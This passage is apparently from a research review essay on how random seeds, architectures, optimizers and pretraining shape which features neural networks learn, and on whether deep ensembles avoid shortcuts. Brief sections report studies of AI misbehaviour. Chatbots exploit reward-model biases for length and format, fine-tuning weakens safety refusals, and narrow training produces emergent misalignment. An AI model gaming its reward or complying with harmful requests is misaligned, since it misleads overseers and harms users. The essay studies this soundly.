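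Other work on the same collection of X-rays suggests that the networks share only some of their errors. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in their seeds to detect cloudy areas in the lungs, then averaged them in groups of up to 20. With 40% of the training images from men, single networks did worse on women. Averaging three networks nearly closed the gap, and averaging 20 improved the result for women by 4.4%, more than for men. Averaging could not have done this if every network had made the same mistakes. However, the researchers had balanced their data by sex and diagnosis before varying the share of men, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an ensemble would handle a strong shortcut.

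How much the seed matters also depends on the pretrained network. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) trained four chest X-ray models with three new seeds each. The standard deviation of AUROC (called AUC in the slab experiments) was at most 0.001 for two of the models and 0.014 for the most sensitive one. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compared calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The standard deviation of the calibration error across three seeds ranged from 0.25 for the steadiest model it names to 2.49 for the least steady. Three seeds are too few for precise estimates, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

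Even modest variation can undermine comparisons between methods. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected published figures for medical imaging and found standard deviations between seeds of 0.002 to 0.024. When they simulated a standard deviation of 0.01, a new method that beat an old one by one percentage point had a high probability of not being better, however large the test set, because a different seed could have reversed the order. Researchers needed a lead of more than three points to be confident. Sanchez and colleagues took their figures from datasets of a few hundred scans. They expect less variation in large datasets but think it may remain substantial within subgroups of patients.

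### Language models since BERT

Three researchers from the 2020 study later helped apply the same approach to reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This tests the reward model unusually harshly, because the adjustment favours whatever answers the model overrates.

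In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 with five seeds at each of three sizes, then trained each copy five times as a reward model. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had nearly the same held-out accuracy. For example, the 25 largest models for judging summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Tuning a chatbot to score highly on one reward model increased the disagreement further.

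Ensembles of five reward models gave better results than single ones, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. The members differed on which answer was best, but they also shared errors that ensembling could not remove. Chatbots trained against an ensemble wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when the goal was general quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Presumably length and format predicted people's preferences in the training data, so all the reward models learned to use them even though they had little to do with quality.

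The random seed can also affect how much fine-tuning weakens a language model's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) took models that refuse harmful requests and trained them further on ordinary instructions, with five seeds per combination of model and dataset. Every combination became more willing to comply with harmful requests with every seed, but the size of the change varied. In the most variable combination, the final harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

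The seed may sometimes affect whether a behaviour appears at all. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) looked for this effect in 12 open-source models and found it consistently across seeds in only two. That figure doesn't show how many of the other ten had it with some seeds and how many never did. The effect appeared late in training, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping early usually prevented it.

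Language models are more alike when researchers test them on ordinary text. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes and found that language modelling was largely stable. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differed between seeds during training. The models first became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, while smaller ones never fully regained their earlier similarity. Predictions converged more reliably for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that image networks share common features and differ in rare ones.

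Networks can also disagree widely because some of them failed to learn the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 language tasks. Pairs of networks agreed on 98% of examples in a film-review sentiment task, but on only 72% in one version of a task about whether one text follows from another. Accuracy on that version averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18 points, compared with an average of 84.0% on another version of the same task. Given so large a spread, some runs had probably failed to learn the task. Those networks are outside the near-optimal set, so their disagreement is not evidence that several good solutions fit the data. D'Amour and colleagues guard against this problem by checking held-out scores first.

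Many studies of language models still can't separate the effects of the data from those of the random seed, mainly because of cost. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight models on each of 13 datasets to test for emergent misalignment, with one run for each of the 104 combinations. It found large differences between models, but its error estimates cover only variation in the test data, so some of those differences could come from the seed.

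## When the random seed decides which feature is learned

In most of the experiments where every seed led to the same feature, that feature had a large advantage, such as being linear when the others were slabs. When Shah and colleagues made all the features equally simple, different seeds led to different features. Both views could therefore be right, but about different datasets. Testing this requires measuring one feature's advantage over another and running experiments that vary it.

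### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two things that can put a feature ahead. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. If nine in ten cows stand on grass and nine in ten camels on sand, the landscape has a predictivity of 0.9. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. A meadow that fills the picture is more available than a strip of grass under the cow's hooves, even if both predict the label equally well. (The "strength" of a feature in the race between two features combined the two.)

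In their main experiments, each example starts as two numbers, a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$, where "core" means intended. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $+\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other. The sign of the number is the best guess at the label, so a larger μ gives a higher predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 takes a μ of 1.28. The researchers then turn the two values into an input of 100 numbers:

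$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how large each feature is in the input. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity.

Neither feature is perfect here, so even the best possible classifier makes some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how far a network goes beyond that:

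$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied too much on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive, as in one condition where it had a predictivity of 0.85 and was 64 times as large as the core feature. A much smaller difference was enough in images. ResNet-18s were trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two values. They were biased towards a circle with four times the area of the square, even when the circle was less predictive.

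The same trade-off appeared on Waterbirds, with the bird's predictivity fixed at 0.99. As the background's predictivity rose, accuracy on conflict inputs fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, cutting patches out of the background or removing the background's colour restored some of that accuracy.

The paper also derives a formula for a very wide network with one layer of ReLUs. In this approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ, so the two features tie when

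$$\alpha_s\,\mu_s = \alpha_c\,\mu_c$$

A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.7 has a μ of 0.52, so it would match a core feature of predictivity 0.9 if it were about 2.4 times as large. Because the derivation uses several approximations, I don't expect the exact ratio to hold in practice.

 Like the earlier theorem about infinite width, the formula can't show how seeds behave near the tie.

The experiments leave the same gap, since Hermann and colleagues report averages, in most cases over ten runs. An average bias of zero could mean that all ten networks used the two features in the right proportions, or that five relied too much on the shortcut and five too little. Ensemble members would agree on conflict inputs in the first case and disagree a great deal in the second.

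### Features that predict the label equally well

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which each feature determined the label on its own, so that all were equally predictive, and then tested them on conflict inputs. The images were drawn shapes and faces, as in the experiment with 100 ResNet-18s two years later. The shapes had three labels, so a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33.3% when any other feature does.

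Three very different architectures all relied mainly on colour, with scores near 100%. Two of them used almost nothing else, while a ResNet-20 also made some use of size, outline and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, the order was ethnicity, gender, then age, and no feature dominated as completely as colour had. When the leading feature was removed from the set, the next one replaced it.

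The order stayed the same across ten random initializations of each experiment. Scores varied little between runs, though the plainest architecture varied somewhat more on faces. So equally predictive features are not always equally likely to be learned. Colour was far more available than orientation, and the networks favoured it with every seed. The result for faces is less certain, because the three labelled features together did not account for the networks' accuracy on ordinary images. The networks had probably also learned an unlabelled feature, and might have used it differently depending on the seed.

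Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by how much of the space of possible weights each feature occupies. Nobody can measure that volume directly, so they used two other methods. In the first, they trained a network to use one feature, shifted its weights by a random amount, and retrained it on the images where all the features agree. Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after large shifts, while those that started near an orientation solution drifted to colour after small ones. In the second, they found paths of near-zero loss between solutions that used different features. Reliance usually switched from one feature to the other once along the path, and quickly. On the path from colour to orientation, the switch happened near the orientation end.

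Both results fit the idea that colour solutions take up most of the space, although a few paths and random shifts can sample very little of a space with so many dimensions. (The order by the first method was also slightly different, with outline ahead of size.)

Simplicity may explain the volumes. The smallest ResNet-20 that could memorize the labels from colour alone had about 1,200 parameters. Size took 4,600 and outline 17,600, and 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Earlier theory, which the paper cites, says that the probability of getting a function f from randomly chosen weights has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially with the function's complexity K(f):

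$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

If the limit were exact and training picked solutions in proportion to their volume, a difference of 1 in $aK$ would give the simpler feature odds of 2 to 1, and a difference of 10 would give it odds of about 1,000 to 1. Neither assumption is strictly true, but the calculation, like the growth race, suggests that the seed matters only when the features are nearly evenly matched.

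### A lead before training starts

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that which feature will dominate can be partly predicted before training. They passed images through an untrained network and fitted a simple classifier to the activity in its upper layers to recover the object's colour, shape or texture. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on data in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly, colour came to dominate shape, and shape came to dominate texture, in line with how easily each had been recovered from the untrained network.

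Training sometimes made the losing feature harder to recover than it had been in the untrained network, even though that feature predicted every label. This partial erasure goes further than gradient starvation, in which the weaker feature only stops growing. A network's random starting weights can therefore hold information that the trained network lacks.

In a second experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 binary digits. An easy feature needed only a single cut, while a hard one needed an XOR computation and matched the label 90% of the time. With 256 training examples, networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

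Hermann and Lampinen also compared networks from separate runs by checking whether pairs of images with similar representations in one network's upper layers also had similar representations in the other's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, two networks trained to recognize shape scored 0.624 and two trained to recognize texture scored 0.408. The texture networks had all learned texture, but they represented it in more varied ways than the shape networks represented shape. Therefore, if ensemble members have different internal representations, that is only weak evidence that they rely on different features.

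### A real tie

Some arithmetic tasks can be solved with many equally good features. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, where 50 + 20 is 11. Networks solve this task by arranging the numbers in circles, and there are 29 possible circles. One has the numbers in their usual order, another goes up in steps of two, and so on. All are the same circle with the numbers renamed, so none is simpler or more predictive than the rest. A trained network typically keeps three to five of them.

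The random starting weights contain a faint trace of every circle. To see whether these traces affected the outcome, the researchers took ten random starting arrangements of the numbers and trained from each one 50 times, with new random choices for everything else. The stronger a circle's initial trace, the more often it survived (correlation 0.85). They also altered the traces by hand. A circle whose trace they made much stronger than the others survived in nearly every run, and one whose trace they made much weaker rarely did.

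This is good evidence that the seed can determine which features a network learns, by giving some of them a small head start. But networks that learn different features disagree only on inputs where those features lead to different answers. Two networks that have learned the task through different circles give the same correct sum for every pair of numbers, so an ensemble of them has a D of 0 on all possible inputs.

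### How the amount of data changes the leading feature

The leading feature also depends on how many examples the network sees. Marty and colleagues describe training as a problem of sending a message. Sender and receiver both have the photographs, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule p, then spends further bits on whatever the rule fails to predict. The total length of this two-part code, for N examples, is

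$$J(p) = L(p) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

where L(p) is the length of the rule. "Grass means cow" is a short rule, but every cow on a beach costs extra bits. A rule about the animal's shape takes longer to describe and leaves fewer exceptions. The first cost is fixed, while the second grows with the number of photographs. If $c$ is a rule's average cost per example, the shape rule becomes the cheaper one when N passes

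$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{shape}} - L_{\text{grass}}}{c_{\text{grass}} - c_{\text{shape}}}$$

The theory assumes that a trained network behaves like the shortest message, so it predicts a switch from grass to shape at N*.

To estimate L for a feature, the researchers made a dataset in which only that feature carried information about the label. They trained networks on larger and larger samples of it and added up the extra loss on new examples before performance levelled off. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

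They tested the theory on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In the first setting, the digit's colour matched the label in 75% of the images and its shape matched in all of them. Networks trained on small samples relied on colour, while those trained on larger samples relied on shape.

In the second setting, more data had the opposite effect. The researchers made 15% of the labels inconsistent with the digit, so a network using shape alone could be at most 85% accurate. Each image also had a column of pixels that showed which of two colour codes applied, and a network that could read the column could get the label from the colour. Reading the column required memorizing 100 patterns. Networks relied on the digit at moderate sample sizes and switched to the patterns at larger ones, so this structural failure appeared only with more data.

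Across variations of both settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, a strong result for a theory of feature learning. To predict which feature will lead, the researchers measured how hard each one is to learn by training the same kind of network on it separately. The theory therefore doesn't explain why colour is easy for a network to learn.

The two messages are equally long at N*, so this is another tie. The theory predicts an abrupt switch there, but in the experiments reliance shifted gradually. Because the results are averages over three to ten runs, it is unclear whether each network used a mixture of features or different networks used different ones, as with the averages of Hermann and colleagues.

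### A few conflict inputs in the training data

The same formula shows why a small number of cows on sand can matter. Suppose the shape rule fits every label and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the grass rule, and the grass rule fails on a share λ of the examples. The grass rule then costs

$$h(\lambda) = -\lambda\log_2\lambda - (1-\lambda)\log_2(1-\lambda)$$

extra bits per example. The 1,000 bits are an arbitrary figure for illustration:

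| Share of conflict inputs | Extra bits per example | Examples before the shape rule is cheaper | Conflict inputs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | none |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88,000 | 88 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12,400 | 124 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 2,130 | 213 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 1,230 | 308 |

The share of conflict inputs rises 250-fold from the second row to the last, but the number needed rises only about 3.5-fold. On this account, roughly the same few hundred photographs would be enough in a small dataset or a large one. Gradient starvation is consistent with this, since it doesn't shrink the gradients from examples that the shortcut gets wrong. But a network can also memorize those examples, as in the noisy slab experiment.

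Experiments on language models show the effect. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa on data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, then added some examples that fitted only the grammatical rule. The standard version needed few or none of these added examples to learn the grammatical rule reliably, and versions with less pretraining generally needed more. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that two quantities predict whether a pretrained model will use a feature: how easily a classifier can extract it from the model's representations, and how much evidence the new training data give for it. Ease of extraction is close to availability, and conflict inputs supply the evidence.

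### Fifty seeds for each mixture of data

If conflict inputs or other changes to the data gradually shift the advantage from one feature to another, seeds should agree at both extremes and may split in between. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) comes closest to testing this. It uses the same task as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which is turning statements into questions, and its training questions fit both a structural rule and a word-order rule. The rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the structural rule moves "does" to the front and the word-order rule moves "doesn't".

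The networks also learned to copy statements, and the researchers varied only those. In some statements, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in the unicorn example, which makes word order a poor guide to the grammar. In others, the extra clause comes at the end. None of the 50 seeds produced a network that learned the structural rule when the training data had no interrupted statements, but most did when all the copied statements were interrupted.

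With certain mixtures, the seed determined which rule a network learned. When 10% of the copied statements had their clause at the end, for example, some networks learned the structural rule and scored about 100% on the conflict inputs, while others learned the word-order rule and scored about 0%. All of them scored 100% on ordinary held-out questions. The two rules were nearly tied even though the two kinds of statement were far from equal in number, so a developer couldn't have found the tie by counting examples.

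In many networks trained on mixtures, accuracy on conflict inputs kept swinging throughout training while ordinary accuracy stayed constant. The rule these networks used at the end therefore depended on when training stopped as well as on the seed. Training was also unstable when the copied statements had only about 5 to 20 distinct grammatical structures, even if all of the statements were interrupted. It became reliable with 50 or more structures.

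These were small networks with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to larger ones. The same pattern may also appear in images. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that ensembles helped most against background shortcuts of intermediate difficulty, where an ensemble of eight raised accuracy on misleading backgrounds from 71.3% to 88.4%.

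### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would vary the gap between two features in small steps, train many seeds at each step, and report how much each network relies on each feature instead of the average. The pictures of circles and squares suit this experiment because researchers can change the relative size of the shapes without changing how well each shape predicts the label.

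If every network near the tie used both features in about the same proportions, seeds would agree at every step and the convergence view would hold even for closely matched features. If the networks split into two groups, it would matter most how wide a range of gaps produced the split. Disagreement over features would be rare if the range were narrow, because it would require a near-perfect balance in the data, but common if the range were wide, since real datasets contain many features and some are likely to be close.

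An ensemble with few seeds may contain no network that learned the less common feature. If 5% of seeds lead to that feature, the chance of this is 77% with five seeds, 8% with 50, and below 1% with 100.

The experiment would then have to move to photographs, where nobody sets the gap by hand. Researchers could vary the size of the bird in Waterbirds, as Hermann and colleagues did, and estimate the gap by training networks on the bird and the background separately, as Marty and colleagues did with digits and colours. They would need to make that estimate before checking which feature the ensemble members had learned, because otherwise they could explain any agreement by a large gap and any split by a small one.

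## Whether a different architecture, optimizer or pretraining changes the feature

Besides their data, the members of a deep ensemble share an architecture, optimizer and training settings, and many start from the same pretrained network. If one of these causes the members to agree on a shortcut, changing it should change the feature they rely on. Several later experiments contradict the 2021 claim by Teney and colleagues that varying the architecture or the training settings has no effect on simplicity bias. That claim was consistent with the work of Shah and colleagues, who had found the bias in every architecture they tried.

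### Learning a new activation function

In a footnote, Teney and colleagues attributed the bias partly to gradient descent, because a network built by hand can generalize arbitrarily badly. Four years later, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attributed it mainly to the architecture, and above all to the activation function, which turns a hidden unit's summed input into its output. They replaced the usual ReLU with a curve made of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines.

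The search for a good curve used one training loop inside another. The inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed. The outer loop measured that network's loss on a validation set and adjusted the curve to lower it. Because each run of the inner loop started from new random weights, the curve could not depend on one favorable initialization.

The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 32 units on collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, with ten classes. Both tiles matched the label in training. In one validation set only the digit matched, and in another only the photograph did. The researchers used each set to learn an activation function that favoured the matching tile. With ReLUs, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. With a learned activation function,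 they relied more on the tile it favoured.

The shift was incomplete, as networks with the photograph curve were still worse at recognizing photographs than networks trained on collages where only the photograph was informative. After enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the result depended on stopping training early. The effect was also less distinct when house numbers replaced the photographs.

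This experiment shows that the architecture can change which feature a network uses. But the researchers needed validation images that separated the two tiles, and a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such images. The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of seeds, because the researchers used very large batches and averaged the weights over the last 50 steps to reduce the variation between runs.

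Developers also have little reason to look for another activation function. On ordinary image classification, a search that started from the ReLU ended close to the GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use, and barely improved accuracy. An ensemble of standard image networks will therefore share this source of bias unless someone removes it.

### Replacing the whole architecture

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared fully connected networks with Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Each feature was a string of binary digits. Its value depended on whether about half of those digits, at fixed positions not given to the network, contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings made a feature harder to learn, and random errors made it less predictive.

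Transformers performed better than fully connected networks with unreliable features but worse with long ones. When a dataset contained two features that differed in length and reliability, though, the two architectures selected features similarly. With 80,000 or more training examples, both learned to use the better feature in every case.

Fully connected networks and Transformers also failed in similar ways on small datasets. In one experiment, five short features each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth, longer feature always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally failed to use the sixth feature when it had 10 or more digits. When Paren supplied an unlimited stream of new examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the Transformers often got worse.

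The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not explain all of these differences. Still, the results suggest that mixing architectures would not reliably produce members that use different features. Scimeca and colleagues' results support this, since all three of their architectures relied mainly on colour.

### How much of parameter space each feature fills

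Scimeca and colleagues explained the preference for colour by arguing that more settings of the weights produce a network that uses colour than one that uses orientation. This explanation implies that the bias exists before training begins. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tested the idea on networks with random weights.

The network in that experiment took seven binary digits and gave a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$, nearly all of which the network could represent. The researchers drew random weights many times and recorded the function each draw produced. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. If all functions had been equally likely, the researchers would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

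*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that deep networks with random weights tend to compute functions whose output stays the same even when much of the input changes. Some simple functions are still unlikely, according to the paper, so two equally simple features need not fill equal volumes of weight space.

The volume depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) studied the bias toward simple functions in networks with random weights, separately from any effect of training, and the 2025 work on activation functions cites it as evidence that ReLUs are critical to the bias. In the later work, moving the weights of a trained ReLU network in random directions produced fairly simple functions, while doing the same to a network with learned activation functions produced much more complex ones. Changing the activation function seems to change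 which functions are common.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) considers the crudest possible training method, which is to draw random weights until a network fits the training data. If each draw succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average. The same reasoning can be applied to an ensemble. Suppose a draw fits the data by using the shortcut with probability $p_s$ and by using the intended feature with probability $p_i$. The share of members that use the intended feature is then

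$$q = \frac{p_i}{p_s + p_i}$$

and two members disagree on a conflict input with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the shortcut fills 1,000 times as much volume, q is about 0.1% and the disagreement about 0.2%.

On this view, changing the optimizer should make little difference, because any method without a strong bias of its own will usually find a good solution in the largest region. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarizes two findings that support this. The first is that the probability of getting a function by sampling random weights that fit the training data correlates well with the probability that gradient descent finds it. The second, from Chiang and colleagues (2023), is that networks still generalize when researchers train them without gradients, even by drawing random weights until some fit the data.

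Both findings leave it uncertain whether two optimizers led to the same shortcut feature, because good scores on ordinary test data don't show which feature a network uses. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) also points out that a bias towards simple functions helps generalization only when simple functions describe the data.

If training is instead a race between features, an optimizer that evens out their growth should sometimes change which one the network relies on.

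### Muon

Muon is an optimizer that evens out growth by design. Gradient descent computes an update G for each weight matrix, and any such matrix is a sum of separate directions of different sizes:

$$G = U S V^\top$$

Here S contains the sizes, and U and V contain the directions. Muon sets all the nonzero sizes to about 1 and updates the weights by $UV^\top$, so it steps as far in weak directions as in strong ones.

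In a network without ReLUs, gradient descent learns a component of strength s in time proportional to 1/s. Dragutinović and colleagues explain that a simplified version of Muon takes time proportional to √s, because all components grow at the same speed and weaker ones have less far to grow. If one component is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time, while simplified Muon takes twice as long to learn it.

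They then tested the full Muon optimizer on their images of digits, in which one pixel revealed the label. To make the pixel and the digit conflict, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. At the pixel's original brightness, a network trained with gradient descent favoured the digit, but one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. The architecture and images were the same, so the optimizer must have changed the dominant feature. This is evidence against the strict form of the volume view.

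Muon was not always worse at avoiding the shortcut. With a brighter pixel, it did better than gradient descent on images without the pixel. (They compared the highest accuracy that each network reached at any point in training, which a developer could find only with images that lack the shortcut.)

But losing the bias towards simple solutions made generalization worse in another task. A network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with gradient descent learned the common rule and handled the other 35 correctly. The one trained with simplified Muon fitted the 14 combinations equally well but memorized them separately, and it did poorly on the rest.

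Yunis tested a network trained with Muon on MNIST-CIFAR by replacing either the digit or the vehicle with one from the other class. The network still did not use the vehicle.

The two results may be compatible. In a network without ReLUs, each component is already a direction in the data, and Muon can strengthen it from the start. A ReLU network can use a pixel directly, but it has to build a feature such as the shape of a truck over several layers, so at first there may be no single direction for the shape that Muon can strengthen. If this is right, changing the optimizer matters most when both features are easy to extract. It also might not make ensemble members disagree, because they will agree as strongly as before if Muon leads every seed to the pixel.

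### Larger training steps

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied it on datasets where the intended feature always matched the label and the shortcut usually did. They trained most networks to 100% training accuracy, then tested them on images where the shortcut carried no information. Accuracy on these images generally rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in per cent, across the rates they tried.

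| Shortcut and intended feature | Network | Conflict inputs in training | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of a digit | ResNet-18 | 2.5% | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Bright digit and dim digit | ResNet-50 | 2.5% | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| Digit and CIFAR-10 photograph | ResNet-18 | 10% | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Digit and CIFAR-10 photograph | Fully connected | 25% | 35.2 | 35.4 |

An ordinary training setting changed feature reliance a great deal for some networks, but hardly at all for the fully connected network in the last row. A Transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on celebrity photographs was in between, with accuracy on its worst group ranging from 40.9% to 48.2%.

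Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect through conflict inputs. Networks usually learn the shortcut first. With a large learning rate, their scores then grow quickly, so they become very confident, even on the conflict inputs they get wrong. Suppose a batch has 90 ordinary examples and 10 conflict inputs, and the network follows the shortcut on all of them. If each score favours the shortcut's label by 1, the conflict inputs account for 32% of the loss. If each score favours it by 5, they account for 99%. The next steps therefore mostly correct the shortcut. With a small learning rate, the network has time to memorize the conflict inputs while keeping the shortcut.

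This mechanism needs conflict inputs in the training data, so it cannot help when every cow in that data stands on grass. It may also explain why searching 180 combinations of training settings did not help in Shah and colleagues' experiment with a noisy linear feature. When that feature failed, its value was close to zero, so a network relying on it would have been unsure about those examples rather than confidently wrong.

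### Learning to generate the image

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given an image. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) instead trained networks to learn the probability of an image given its label. To classify a new image, such a network estimates the image's probability under each label, multiplies it by how common that label is, and chooses the label with the highest result.

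The image experiments used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. To classify a photograph, the procedure adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise once given the label "cow" and once given the label "camel", and chooses the label with the smaller error. An ordinary classifier can reach a low training loss using only the grass. A diffusion model also has to reproduce the animal, so after learning the grass it can still reduce its loss by learning the cow.

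The table compares these networks with ordinary classifiers. "Shifted" means accuracy on the worst-performing group, on data from a new setting, or both. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Ordinary, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| Celebrity hair colour | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
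| Tissue slides, new hospital | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Online comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative networks did better on shifted data in all five cases, without any information about the shortcuts. The gain on Waterbirds is one of the largest effects of any training change described here. However, their in-distribution accuracy on online comments was almost 11 points lower, so a developer who looked only at ordinary held-out data would have rejected them. The two kinds of classifier also used different architectures, which may account for part of the difference.

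A model that has learned both features could still rely on either one when they conflict. For a cow on sand, assuming "camel" may help the model reconstruct the sand, while assuming "cow" helps it reconstruct the animal. The sand covers more of the picture, so the model could still answer "camel" if its training data contained no cows on sand. Waterbirds does not test this case, because its backgrounds only partly predict the kind of bird.

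### Starting from the same pretrained network

Pretraining gives every ensemble member the same starting features. Yunis shows how much of a shared start can survive later training by splitting one training run into two branches and comparing their final weight matrices. Branches that had shared enough early training to be joined by a straight low-loss path also shared the largest directions in their weight matrices. Networks with different random starts did not share these directions, even if they later saw the same data in the same order. Adding enough random noise to the weights partway through training removed both the low-loss path and the shared directions.

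The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between separate starts, because it doesn't correct for the numbering of hidden units. But it suggests that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to agree because they keep its strongest directions and change the weaker ones. Yunis also cites earlier findings that such networks stay within one low-loss region, though the two clusters of BERTs show that this isn't always true.

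The most extreme form of sharing is to freeze the pretrained part of the network, called the backbone, and train only small classifiers, called heads, on top. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* with spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. They trained each backbone to classify satellite images, then trained five heads on top of it with the same images. The heads started from different weights but received identical features and labels, which tends to make their predictions highly correlated.

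The researchers measured how well disagreement between predictors separated familiar images from two sets of unfamiliar ones, where 50% is chance. For one architecture, five separate networks scored 95.2% and 95.6% on the two sets. Three backbones with five heads each scored 93.3% and 94.4%, even though they supplied three times as many predictions. For the other architecture, the gap was half a point or less.

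These backbones had learned the same task as the heads, so the experiment is only a rough guide to general pretraining. It also did not include a known shortcut. Still, heads that receive identical features should tend to give the same answers, which may be why the small networks trained on one pretrained image network had such highly correlated scores.

Gender tests on BERT showed that ensemble members can differ more when they come from different pretraining runs. This variety also improved ensembles of reward models.

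### Language models from different developers

Commercial language models come from separate training runs at different companies, often with different architectures and data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

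These results show that models from different companies still make correlated errors, but they don't establish that shared shortcuts are the cause. Good models could also match because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, or because the answer key is wrong and the correct answer they all chose is counted as an error. The models may also have learned the same false statement from the same web pages. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change one cue at a time, such as the length or position of an option, and see whether the models change their answers together.

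## What ensemble disagreement measures and what it misses

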